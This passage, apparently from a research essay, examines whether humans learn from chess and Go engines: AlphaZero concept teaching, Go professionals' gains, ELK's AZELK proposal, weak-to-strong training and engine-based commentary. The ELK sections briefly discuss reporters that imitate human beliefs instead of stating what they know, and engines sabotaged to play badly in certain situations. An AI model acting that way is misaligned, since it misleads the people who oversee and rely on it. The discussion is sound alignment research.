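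Schut and colleagues acknowledge that priming may explain part of the improvement and that the size of the effect is unclear. They argue that it should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas. This is a reasonable argument about finding moves, but a grandmaster who finds a strange move must still decide whether to trust it. In a tournament, it is often sensible not to trust a sacrifice that one can't calculate to the end. The players learned from AlphaZero's solutions that such moves tend to be right in these puzzles.

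Elsewhere in the article, Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero have different aims. AlphaZero plays for the objectively best result, while people may also exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. Some of the Phase 1 answers that differed from AlphaZero's may therefore have been good practical choices. The players' scores would also rise if they began to answer with AlphaZero's aim in mind.

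The AI student had a control, a second copy taught with random positions, but the grandmasters did not. This matters because the student that learned from prototypes also improved on random positions, and the grandmasters could have improved in a similar way.

The chess blogger jk_182 raises a different doubt in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024), a post on Lichess. He thinks strong players often know a concept and notice it in a position, but choose another move because they miss a critical detail in their calculations. The queen sacrifice is a good example. Provoking a weakness near the king is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues also say, but to see why it is so effective here, a player must find a line in which White gives up the queen four moves after the bishop move, and judge the resulting position correctly.

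If jk_182 is right, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, and that ability doesn't count as superhuman knowledge. Weaker calculation would explain their low scores in Phase 1 better than their improvement in Phase 3, because nobody gets much better at calculating in an hour. His argument mainly weakens the claim that the missed moves reveal concepts unknown to people.

### Can a concept exist without a description?

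Nobody has explained clearly what the bishop move and the queen move have in common. Schut and colleagues write that the concept uses tactics and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the player's pieces. That is true of much good chess, so someone with only this description could not pick out the concept's positions from a collection of well-played games.

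Readers of jk_182's post had the same difficulty. In the discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the user CheckRaiseMate wrote that he couldn't find a common theme in the two positions, so he couldn't use the concept to play better. He asked whether something impossible to put into words is a concept or just a random mixture of information from the network. jk_182 answered that it might be several known concepts working together and that people would need more examples to find out. Another user pointed out that players can act on a concept long before they can put it into words.

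Strong players often recognise a promising position at once and find the reasons later, so a grandmaster may have learned something from the prototypes without being able to describe it. But then there should be some other sign that the player has the concept, such as being able to sort unfamiliar positions into those where it applies and those where it doesn't. The experiment didn't test this. A higher score on a mixture of puzzles can come from a general change in style as easily as from learning three separate concepts.

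In Phase 1, before AlphaZero had taught them anything, the players solved a quarter of the puzzles. Under the preprint's rule, a solution counted only if the reasoning was also right, so the knowledge needed for those 13 solutions was already within human reach. The first player's three concepts are better candidates for superhuman knowledge, since that player solved none of the 12 puzzles. But each concept was given to only one player, so other grandmasters might have solved some of them.

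The experiment measured which moves the grandmasters chose in selected positions, shortly after they had studied similar ones. It didn't measure whether they played better games, or whether they would still find such moves a month later. People have sometimes overstated the result. For example, *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong that connects the study to ELK, says that grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero's.

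### Later work on teaching people

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the grandmaster study or used an engine's internal representations to teach weaker players. Lomasov and colleagues adapted the method for finding concept vectors, but they used it to examine a network rather than to teach anyone.

The nearest follow-up, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), uses a different kind of task to examine whether people can learn a strategy that a machine discovered, keep using it and pass it on. The researchers designed the task to favour this, for instance by letting people see that the machine's strategy was better and learn it from one another. The paper contrasts such discoveries with those of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which makes superhuman predictions but has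 not yet given scientists new intuitions.

AlphaZero's concepts only partly meet these conditions. The grandmasters could see from the continuations that AlphaZero's moves worked, and they seem to have learned something from them. It is unknown whether they could teach what they learned to others. A player who can't describe a concept might still teach it by choosing good examples, as AlphaZero did, but would first have to recognise which positions show the concept.

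### A trial that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would teach different concepts to different players and then test everyone on all of them. Suppose researchers put three concepts in set A and three in set B. Half of the players study AlphaZero's solutions for A, and the other half those for B. Then everyone solves the same new puzzles from both sets.

Let S(A, B) be the share of B's puzzles that the players who studied A get right, and define the other three scores in the same way. The benefit of studying a particular set is

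E = ½[S(A, A) − S(B, A)] + ½[S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

Each bracket compares two groups on the same puzzles, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Priming should cancel out too, because both groups have seen equally strange solutions. If everyone solves 47% of the puzzles in each set, E is zero, however low the scores were before the teaching. If players solve 52% of the puzzles from the set they studied and 42% from the other set, the average is still 47%, but E is 10 percentage points, and that part of the improvement is due to the concepts. The estimate would be too low if the two sets shared some ideas, so researchers should choose sets that are as different as possible.

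Four players are too few to separate the effect of priming from the rest of the improvement. If half of the 22-point improvement came from priming, the trial would have to distinguish a score of 36% from one of 47%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 310 answers in each condition, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. If every player attempts 12 puzzles from each set, that means 26 players, and probably more, because answers from the same player or to the same puzzle are not fully independent.

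Researchers could hardly recruit that many world champions, but they could recruit ordinary grandmasters or strong amateurs. Schut and colleagues suggest that other groups may need to be taught differently. Weaker players could show whether people can learn the concepts from examples. Showing that the concepts are new to humanity would still require a few of the best players, or at least evidence that the best players fail the same puzzles.

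The published prototypes for all 13 concepts would be enough for the basic version, with four teaching puzzles and four test puzzles per concept, so anyone could run it without access to AlphaZero.

A third group should study surprising AlphaZero moves selected without concept vectors. The grandmasters saw only positions and continuations, and researchers used the network's activations to decide which positions to group together. If the third group did as well as the others on the test, searching inside the network would have added nothing to the teaching.

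The judges should not know which group a player belonged to. Since AlphaZero can be wrong, they should also accept any other move that a different engine rates as equally good. They should record the moves that players considered as well as the ones they chose. If players considered more good moves, that would suggest they had learned to see something. If they considered the same moves but chose the strange ones more often, priming would be the better explanation, unless E was also clearly above zero.

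Longer lessons might produce a larger effect. Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them. The grandmaster who put the bishop on e3 could then have played the queen sacrifice with the pawn still on h7 and seen it fail.

A few weeks later, researchers could test the players again and ask them to sort new positions by concept. They could also ask each player to teach one concept, in any words or examples they liked, to a colleague who had not taken part. If the colleague then did better on that concept than on the others, the knowledge would have passed from one person to another without AlphaZero's help.

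## What players learned from engines without looking inside them

In the grandmaster study, researchers used AlphaZero's activations to choose the positions that the players saw. Players normally learn from engines without this help. They study an engine's games, check what it would have played in their own, and try to work out the reasons for its moves. If this teaches them as much as a concept found inside the network would, there is little point in searching the network for lessons.

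Professional Go gives the best measure of how much people learn this way, because there are decades of recorded games from before AlphaGo, and anyone could download a superhuman engine within about two years of its victory over Lee Sedol.

### How much professional Go improved

For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo as the judge. In every position, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after its own preferred move and after the move the professional chose. The quality of the professional's move is

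quality = 100 − (w_engine − w_player)

where both chances are percentages. If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the professional's gives 51%, the quality is 97.

The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. In a regression that controlled for player and stage of the game, ordinary moves were about 0.6 percentage points better after superhuman engines arrived. This average includes the many ordinary moves that had little room for improvement. About 40% of all moves in the data matched KataGo's.

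Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 professional moves from around the time a strong engine became public. They found that players made better moves after its release, with fewer and smaller errors. The improvement was largest early in the game, and greater for younger players and for players in countries with more exposure to AI. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, put the gain that Choi and colleagues measured at more than half a percentage point within a year, levelling off at two points in less than two years.

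Both studies use an engine to judge the play of people who have been learning from engines. Players who merely learned to choose moves that engines rate highly would also score higher, even if those moves worked no better against human opponents. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups, so its evaluations can be badly wrong, although such groups must be rare in the first 60 moves. The results of the games can't show whether the players improved, because when all professionals improve together they still win half their games against one another. A fairer test would be whether players with access to an engine start to beat those without it.

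### Moves alone, and moves with evaluations

Data from South Korea come close to providing that comparison. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, and evaluated them with Leela Zero, an open-source engine released in October 2017. By Leela Zero's estimate, the average move left the player with a win probability 3.52 percentage points lower than the engine's choice would have. The median difference was 1.68 points.

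The games fall into three periods. Before March 2016, professionals had only human games to learn from. For the next 19 months they could also study AlphaGo's moves, but had to guess the reasons for them. After October 2017 they could put any position into Leela Zero, which showed candidate moves, the chance of winning after each one, and the predicted continuation. The gap between the professionals and the engine barely narrowed in the second period but narrowed markedly in the third.

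Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and some professionals were serving, without access to engines, when Leela Zero came out. Only players with access improved significantly after its release. This is the best evidence that the engines caused the improvement, since both groups were professionals during the same period.

It has weaknesses, though. Soldiers presumably also had less time to study and fewer strong opponents, which would have held them back with or without Leela Zero. And one group's improvement was statistically significant while the other's wasn't, but that doesn't prove that the groups differed, especially if few players were in service.

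The comparison between AlphaGo and Leela Zero is also confounded. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude from it that people learn from an engine's reasoning process and not from its actions alone. But Leela Zero differed from AlphaGo in more than the evaluations it displayed. It supplied unlimited examples and let players analyze their own mistakes. It also came later, so some of the gain in the third period may be a delayed effect of studying AlphaGo.

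The win probabilities and expected moves that the Korean researchers call reasoning are still output in the sense used here, and they don't show why a move is good. But a player who can query the engine freely can investigate why. A player who suspects that a move works because a nearby group is weak can add a stone to strengthen the group, then check whether the engine still recommends the move. Jenner and colleagues similarly altered chess positions to find out what Leela's network depended on, and this part of their method needs no access to activations.

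### Principles or memorised moves

Professionals could have improved just by memorising what the engines play. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing every move that matched KataGo's top choice from their 71 years of games. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement, so copying KataGo's top choices can't explain the whole gain. Professionals might still have been copying another engine's top choices, or moves that KataGo ranked a close second.

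Next they looked at how the gain varied with the stage of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had followed a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the collection. Players could not have memorised whole-board answers for so many new positions, yet move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. It also rose in replies played immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

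These tests count against memorising whole games, but Go players also memorise local sequences, which can appear on an otherwise new board. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example from two games, played in 1916 and 2017. The games have the same first three moves and then diverge, but both later contain the same five moves in one corner, as moves 8 to 12 in the older game and moves 10 to 14 in the newer one. If an engine had improved that corner sequence, a player could have memorised the improvement and used it on boards that nobody had seen before. The player would still need some judgement to decide whether the sequence suited the rest of the board.

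After AlphaGo, professionals in the Korean data played their first 50 moves better, but their gap to the engine from move 51 to move 140 stayed about the same. These figures count only a player's own moves, so the fiftieth comes about 100 moves into the game. Players still had plenty to learn there, since the gap was widest between moves 31 and 60. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle of the game is too complex, and varies too much from one game to the next, for players to find strategies they can reuse.

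If professionals had absorbed the engine's general judgement of positions, some of it should have helped them after move 50. However, the measure may hide part of such a benefit, because a mistake of a given size changes the chance of winning most when the game is close. If both players now handle the opening better, more games will still be close at move 50, and the same later mistakes will reduce the chance of winning by more. Professionals could then be playing the middle game somewhat better while their measured gap stayed the same. Measuring mistakes in points of territory would avoid this problem.

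On this evidence, professionals learned more than fixed sequences of moves. They probably learned how to handle certain kinds of early positions, and benefited less in positions unlike any they had studied.

### Did the engines make players more inventive?

Shin and colleagues also asked whether professionals had started to play new moves. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games, and subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty score. A game whose first new sequence appears at move 10 therefore scores 50. The score rose sharply after the engines arrived, even though it should fall as the archive grows and more sequences have already been played.

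The new moves also became better. The regression gives these averages, in percentage points, relative to other moves before the engines:

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Professionals used to lose an average of 0.61 points when they left known sequences of moves. The loss later fell to only about 0.09 points compared with other moves of the same period.

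Some of the new moves might have been new to the archive but already familiar to professionals who had studied with engines at home. Shin and colleagues therefore added 600,000 moves from games that an engine played against itself, dated them to just before the engines' arrival, and recalculated the scores. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But 600,000 moves are a small sample of what thousands of hours of private study could turn up, so this only partly removes the doubt.

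The regression gives little support to the idea, suggested by the study's title, that novelty produced the improvement. By definition, a game has only one first new move, out of as many as 60 moves in the data. If novel moves gained 0.515 points more than the rest, they added only about 0.515/60 ≈ 0.009 points to the average gain per move, compared with 0.6 from the general improvement. This calculation leaves out any better positions that new moves may have led to afterwards. Shin and colleagues say they have not established a causal chain from novelty to quality.

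Just seeing an engine's move might help players without teaching them a new concept, because they may overlook a better move that they already know enough to appreciate. Gobet and Sala describe an experiment in which chess experts who had a familiar solution in mind failed to find a better one, and performed about one standard deviation worse than a control group. A list of the engine's candidate moves would bring the better move to such an expert's attention.

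### Four centuries of Go openings

Beheim's figures put the new moves in proportion. He collected 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, and concentrated on the first two moves, which largely determine what type of opening follows. To measure how much openings changed from one year to the next, he compared the two distributions P and Q of opening moves with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

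JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Schut and colleagues used KL divergence to compare a student's policy with its teacher's. For openings, it is zero if players choose them in the same proportions in both years, and it grows as the proportions differ more.

This number jumped in 2018, then returned to its level from before AlphaGo. Moves three to five followed the same pattern. Some rare openings came back, but no new family of openings emerged. Japanese professionals had changed their openings far more in the 1930s, when they tried many radical ones, most of which later fell out of use.

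Beheim's results and those of Shin and colleagues are compatible, because a professional can start with the same two moves as in 2010 and still play the next 40 better. The openings suggest that M∩H, the knowledge that engines and people share, was already large at this stage of the game. Engines that had learned without human games mostly confirmed the families of openings that people had settled on in the twentieth century. Beheim points out that AlphaGo's style would have seemed completely alien to players in feudal Japan.

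Players can change which moves they play without understanding the game any better. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a particular eighth move in a popular opening. The move had a respectable record, but it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. An engine's win probability carries at least as much authority as Go Seigen did, so players can drop a move simply because the engine rates it poorly. Choi and colleagues report that professionals' moves agreed more closely with the engine's suggestions as they improved, but either deference or understanding would produce that agreement.

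### Why chess improved less

AlphaZero-type chess engines had no comparable effect on elite players. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by three groups: the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20, and the top 20 over 65. They compared each move with Stockfish 16's choice.

The juniors' play improved abruptly around 1999, when strong chess programs and the internet had become widely available. The top 20 improved gradually. After neural engines arrived in the late 2010s, neither group improved, and both played somewhat worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic or shorter time limits. The seniors improved, but their improvement began before the new engines came out, and the data for earlier years were sparse. The article's results don't support the claim in its introduction that play improved markedly at both points.

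Over the whole period, the accuracy of the top 20 players correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that players learned from engines, since any two things that rise steadily over 36 years will be correlated.

The difference between the games probably comes from the strength of the engines players already had. By Bilalić and colleagues' figures, the best Go program before AlphaGo was rated about 2,000, while the best human was close to 4,000. Go professionals had nothing to learn from that program, and then suddenly they could learn from one rated above 5,000. Chess players had already worked for more than ten years with engines stronger than themselves, and the first neural engines added less than 30 Elo points. An older comparison that Bilalić and colleagues cite fits this explanation. In the 1980s, West German players with access to chess computers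 improved more than Soviet players without them, but the computers helped only players weaker than the machine.

The study could also have missed some learning. It left out the first ten moves of every game, treating them as well-known theory, but in Go people learned most about the early moves. Its measures are also based on agreement with Stockfish, so a player who switches from a quiet move to a sacrifice that Stockfish rates as equally good gets no credit, even if human opponents find the sacrifice much harder to answer.

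The best-known case of a player learning from AlphaZero is Magnus Carlsen, who was world champion at the time. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. In June 2019, Carlsen said that his hero AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He had begun to sacrifice material for long-term activity more often. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he played 125 top-level games without losing, winning 42 and drawing 83.

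Carlsen's account is good evidence that a strong player can take ideas from an engine's published games without an explanation or access to the network. It is uncertain whether those ideas made him stronger. Bilalić and colleagues found that his moves in 2018 and 2019 were among the most accurate of his career, but slightly less accurate than those he played around 2012 and 2013. His unbeaten run could have had many causes, and by then he could also analyse with Leela Chess Zero.

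### Passing a machine's idea from person to person

Carlsen learned directly from AlphaZero, and other players may learn the same ideas from him. An idea is more securely part of human knowledge if people also learn it from one another. Two laboratory experiments used simple planning tasks to examine when this happens.

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) arranged players in chains of eight. Each player saw the previous player's solution in a 15-second animation, then chose a route of eight moves through a network of gains and losses. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm. It performed about as well as a person overall but was more willing to accept a large loss for later gains. The next person in the chain did better as a result, but the benefit soon disappeared because people copied solutions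 with large losses less faithfully and returned to their usual habits.

The second experiment, whose preprint was mentioned in the discussion of the grandmasters, had a more lasting effect. For *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) designed networks in which always taking the best immediate reward earns at most 2,000 points over ten moves. Players who first accept three losses of 50 can then collect seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650. A learning algorithm found this strategy within five minutes of training. Only one of the 600 people in groups without a machine found it.

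In 15 other groups, three machines joined five people in the first of five generations only. Later players saw how well members of the previous generation had scored and chose one to learn from. In 9 of the 15 groups, people in every later generation used the machines' strategy. Every network was new, so they had not memorised a route. Depending on the generation, about 30% to 50% of the players described the strategy in writing.

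The machines' strategy of taking the losses first can be stated in one sentence. When the researchers tried out other tasks beforehand, people found the simple strategies by themselves but could not learn or pass on those that required long, exact sequences of moves. So people can learn and pass on only a limited range of the machine discoveries that they would not make themselves.

A player can use an endgame table to look up the right move at every turn and win, but the table doesn't group the moves into plans or explain them. To win without the table, a player needs rules that are short enough to remember and right in nearly every position that arises. If the shortest accurate description of a win is a long list of special cases, a player can't learn it even with perfect information. An engine's continuation in a middlegame also lacks plans and explanations, and unlike the table's moves,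 it may be wrong.

### What concept extraction has to beat

Ordinary study with an engine is therefore a hard baseline to beat. It improved the play of a whole profession in real games, whereas the grandmasters improved on selected puzzles. Anyone can also do it at home with KataGo or Leela, while Schut and colleagues needed AlphaZero's activations and checkpoints.

A fair trial would have two groups of players study for the same number of hours. One group would study prototypes of extracted concepts. The other would have free use of the engine, including its candidate moves, evaluations and expected continuations. The second group should also get well-chosen material, which can be selected without looking inside the network. A program can go through a player's games, find the worst mistakes, and sort them by stage of the game or type of position.

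Extraction has the most promise to improve on ordinary study where that study has stalled. In Go, that is the middle of the game, where professionals were still several percentage points per move behind Leela Zero after more than two years with open-source engines. In chess, it is among the top 20 players, who have had superhuman engines for most of their careers. Researchers could measure players' performance in later games as well as on puzzles.

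Extraction could also be worthwhile if players learned the same things faster that way. Go professionals needed up to two years to reach the full gain that Choi and colleagues measured, while the grandmasters spent about an hour with AlphaZero's solutions. Nobody has yet compared the two methods over equal periods of study.

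## Training an engine to answer questions about the board

A player studying with an engine normally sees its moves, evaluations and expected continuations, and has to work out from them whether, for example, a group of stones is safe. In the online discussion of the ELK report, a reader suggested training a version of AlphaZero, called AZELK, that could explain in words why it chose a move or gave a position a certain value. The reader asked whether building it would be significant progress on ELK.

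The reply, apparently by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, was that AZELK would be a fine model for many parts of the problem. But the AZELK he then described only reports facts about the board and does not explain its choices.

### The design and its conditions

One network learns to play Go and to answer questions about positions, training on both tasks together. Amateurs teach it to answer questions by supplying answers or giving feedback on the network's answers. The aim is for the network to answer correctly whenever it knows the answer, even if the amateurs couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

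The part of a Go program trained to answer questions about the board is what the ELK report calls a reporter. Christiano and colleagues argued that such training could produce a human simulator, which outputs what people would believe, instead of a direct translator. An experiment would show whether this happens. If it does, researchers would have a working example of the failure on which to test remedies.

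Christiano wanted the questions to be about the network's knowledge from a single evaluation, without search. The test is interesting only if that evaluation is much better than the judgement of the people asking. He suggested using Go players of about 10 kyu (casual players well above beginner level) or weaker. Using experts would make the test less like the long-run problem, in which people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

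The amateurs must still know some Go, because the questions have to use concepts they already have, ideally a rich set of connected ones. If someone knows nothing about the game, the network may have no knowledge that would be meaningful to them, and ELK doesn't require it to output an answer. Training also requires human answers, explanations and discussions, because nothing else ties a word like "alive" to what people mean by it.

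For the same reason, AZELK doesn't require teaching people Go. ELK is meant to let people say what they want in terms they already understand, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Christiano wrote that explaining the principles of Go to a newcomer would be worth studying but would be a different problem.

He was most interested in questions that extra computation cannot settle. Many questions about Go can be answered by a longer search, or by a *debate*, in which two copies of a system argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. He would allow such methods until researchers found a question they could not answer with them, and thought they might need to use fairly weak players to find one. He worried most about cases where the network's own concepts do not match the words in the question. These probably occur in Go, but in a subtler form than in the ELK report.

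The reader also asked whether AZELK could expose an engine that someone had sabotaged, for example by training it to play badly in certain situations. Christiano didn't think so. An engine could truthfully answer that a group is in danger and then fail to defend it. A person might notice the mismatch, but only in positions that trigger the sabotage. Even then, the mismatch would not prove sabotage, since Leela's network, which nobody tampered with, sometimes finds the right move but ranks another one first.

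He also thought board games might not have much latent structure. The rules and the visible stones determine everything about a Go position, so an honest reporter may have relatively little to reveal.

### One question and two answers

Suppose White has a group in the corner that encloses six empty points, and it is Black's turn. A group is safe if it can form two separate *eyes*, enclosed spaces that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. The question is "Can Black capture this group?"

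In one six-point shape, Black can play on the central point and prevent White from making two eyes. A weak amateur might think that six points are plenty of room for two eyes and answer "no". If the group has this shape and the network represents the stones as lost, the honest answer is "yes", but a network imitating the amateur would answer "no".

If the training set includes this question with the amateur's label, training penalises the honest answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even a flawless list of answers doesn't train the system to favour the truth over what people think is true.

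A stronger engine can determine whether the group survives by searching for White's best defence after Black's move. Researchers would use these results only in the final test, because training on them would give the network a reliable source of correct answers.

Suppose they ask 1,000 questions like this one, and the amateurs answer 700 correctly. A copy of the network trained on correct answers to other questions gets 950 right, and a copy trained on the amateurs' answers gets 750. The second copy has recovered

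(750 − 700) / (950 − 700) = 20%

of the gap. A perfect imitator of the amateurs would recover 0%, and an honest reporter with access to everything the network knows would recover about 100%. The 950 is only an estimate of what the network knows, because training on correct answers may also teach it something new.

This score can be misleading if the amateurs' mistakes are random. Suppose each amateur answers every question correctly 70% of the time and makes a random mistake otherwise. A model that learned to output the most common answer would be right almost every time, although it had only learned to predict amateurs. Questions that most amateurs get wrong in the same way, such as the one about the six-point group, would expose this.

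A network trained only by self-play might also make the test too easy. It starts with no model of what amateurs believe, so reporting its own evaluation may be easier than learning to predict theirs. Researchers could make the test harder by also training the network to predict amateurs' moves, which would give it a model of how they think.

The question about the corner group is easy to score, but it isn't the kind that worried Christiano most, because one side in a debate could show the amateur Black's central move and play out the next few moves. A harder question would be whether a group is what Go players call *heavy*, meaning too valuable to give up but awkward to defend. An engine can estimate how many points White would lose with the group, but people would still have to decide how large a loss makes a group heavy. Researchers would probably have to start with questions an engine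 can score, then see whether the same training gives sensible answers to vaguer ones.

### Why teaching grandmasters is a different problem

The grandmaster study reverses most of these conditions. Its whole purpose was to teach experts concepts that had no names. Teaching the experts successfully would not produce a reporter, and even a perfect AZELK might not make anyone a better player.

There are still good reasons to value the teaching. Schut and colleagues argue that the hidden knowledge in highly capable systems could advance human knowledge and performance. A scientist with an equally capable system would presumably want to learn new ideas from it, as well as get correct answers to questions phrased in terms of ideas the scientist already has.

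Teaching might also help with ELK. An amateur who learns why Black's central move works will label similar groups correctly in future and can judge longer debates about them. That leaves fewer questions on which an honest reporter and a human simulator would give different answers. But people learn slowly, and nobody could hold everything a strong engine knows in mind at once, whereas a reporter only has to answer one question at a time.

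### Weak supervisors and chess puzzles

Training an engine on amateurs' answers takes many hours of human work. A less laborious experiment replaces the amateurs with a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used this approach at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with language models from the GPT-4 family. Chess puzzles were one of their three settings. They present the approach as a general way to study problems like ELK by experiment.

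They first trained a small model on 50,000 Lichess puzzles with the correct solutions. They then trained a larger model on the small model's answers to another 50,000 puzzles, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct solutions. They tested on 5,000 puzzles and counted only the first move. Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, is the fraction calculated above for the Go questions.

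With the smallest supervisors, the student models recovered almost none of the gap. When the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, students could recover more than 40%. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, which is discouraging for ELK, where the supervisor may be far weaker than the system. On language tasks, larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap.

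Some large students trained by very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without any puzzle training. The weak labels must have suppressed ability that these models already had. But larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, so the students didn't simply copy them.

Burns and colleagues got better results by placing two intermediate models of increasing size between the smallest model and the final student, with each model supervising the next. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off with direct training. In an equivalent for AZELK, amateurs might train a weak engine to answer questions, and that engine would then help train a stronger one.

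The experiment elicits moves that solve chess puzzles. A chess engine already outputs moves, but AZELK requires translating the engine's knowledge into human concepts. The student models also learned much of their chess from games by people rated 1,800 or higher, so their knowledge was not superhuman. Burns and colleagues warn that knowledge people express in a model's training data may be easier to elicit than knowledge the model develops without such examples. They also warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the students imitated the errors of small models. Both differences could make their results too optimistic.

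*Trust Functions* (2026) again uses chess puzzles, but with Qwen3 models, and tries to learn when the student should trust its weak teacher. The models get a list of the pieces and their squares instead of the moves of the game so far. For each model, the researchers tried several settings for generating answers and reported the best accuracy, which tends to make the scores slightly too high.

### Commentary with an engine's help

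Chess commentary is closer to AZELK's task, because a commentator has to describe a position in human terms. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang, Yu and Wan, 2019) trained a neural engine together with models that wrote comments, so that the models could use the engine's internal representations. The models learned from human comments, as in AZELK, but the goal was to write good commentary, not to give true answers where the human commentators were wrong.

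*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) describes a later system that paired a language model with a conventional engine. The system's judgments of whether a move was good agreed with those of engines, but the text that followed was sometimes false. It made more errors when it commented on several aspects of a move at once. The model could use the engine's score to judge whether a move was good, but it had to supply the reasons itself.

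Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to draw the reasons for a move from an engine's activations. They scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish 8's formulas for concepts such as king safety. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on Leela's activations to separate the highest-scoring 5% of positions from the lowest-scoring 5%, which gave them a concept vector. To comment on a move, they measured every concept before and after the move and passed the concepts that changed most to GPT-4o, which wrote the comment.

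Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1,776 judged the comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, comments by GPT-4o alone scored 0.36 for correctness, rising to 0.43 with Leela's evaluation and 0.60 with the concepts as well. Comments by people on a chess forum scored 0.62. The judges agreed moderately well about correctness, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

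Kim and colleagues also asked the judges what was wrong with each comment. The table shows how often they reported each type of error:

| Error | GPT-4o | With evaluation | With concepts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or missing piece | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Misjudged immediate advantage | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong verdict on the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

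The concepts helped with errors that a player can check by looking at the board or calculating a few moves, but not with long-term judgement, where an amateur has most to learn from an engine. Stockfish's old formulas may be too crude for this, or the method may have picked the wrong concepts, because a concept that changes after a move isn't necessarily the reason the move is good.

The scoring has the same weakness as AZELK's training. If a comment correctly described a long-term advantage that Leela had detected but a 1,776-rated player would miss, the judges might mark it as wrong, so the last two rows may include some correct comments. A stronger engine could have checked the verdicts on moves, though not every claim about why the moves were good.

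### Language models that read an engine

More recent systems connect a language model to the engine's activations. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares a language model that receives a chess agent's internal state with a version that receives the agent's output as text. The text version did worse, and its reward for writing commentary did not improve during training with the same amount of computation. This suggests that the internal state contains useful information that the text leaves out.

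The closest system to AZELK so far is QUEEN, from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). It joins a Leela network to SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model with almost no chess training. New connections let the language model read Leela's layers, from the early ones to the last. In the first stage of training, both networks stayed frozen and only the connections and some new word representations changed, so the system had to learn to use what Leela had already computed.

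The simplest training questions were about where the pieces stood, and others were about legal moves, checks and captures. Harder ones asked the same things about the position after a given sequence of up to eight moves. A program generated and checked all the answers. This stage resembles AZELK in form but lacks its central difficulty, because the answers contained no human mistakes for the model to imitate and no question required judgement.

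QUEEN then learned to write explanations, starting with examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Over seven further rounds, QUEEN explained the positions its candidate moves led to, and another language model combined these explanations into one for the original position. Stockfish helped remove bad examples before QUEEN trained on the rest.

The table compares QUEEN with two much larger language models. Each rating is an estimate on the Lichess scale from only 32 games. The last column is a score out of 5 for whether the text uses chess ideas correctly and avoids inventing things.

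| Model | Rating | Puzzles with a sound first move | Puzzles with a sound full line | Use of chess ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2,697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |

QUEEN plays the best moves but gives the worst explanations. Its moves are close to the standard of a typical grandmaster, but it sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board, and the step that combines explanations can pass these errors on. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the scores in the last column, including those for its own explanations. Even so, a system that plays good moves can evidently give false reasons for them, as the 2022 commentary system also did.

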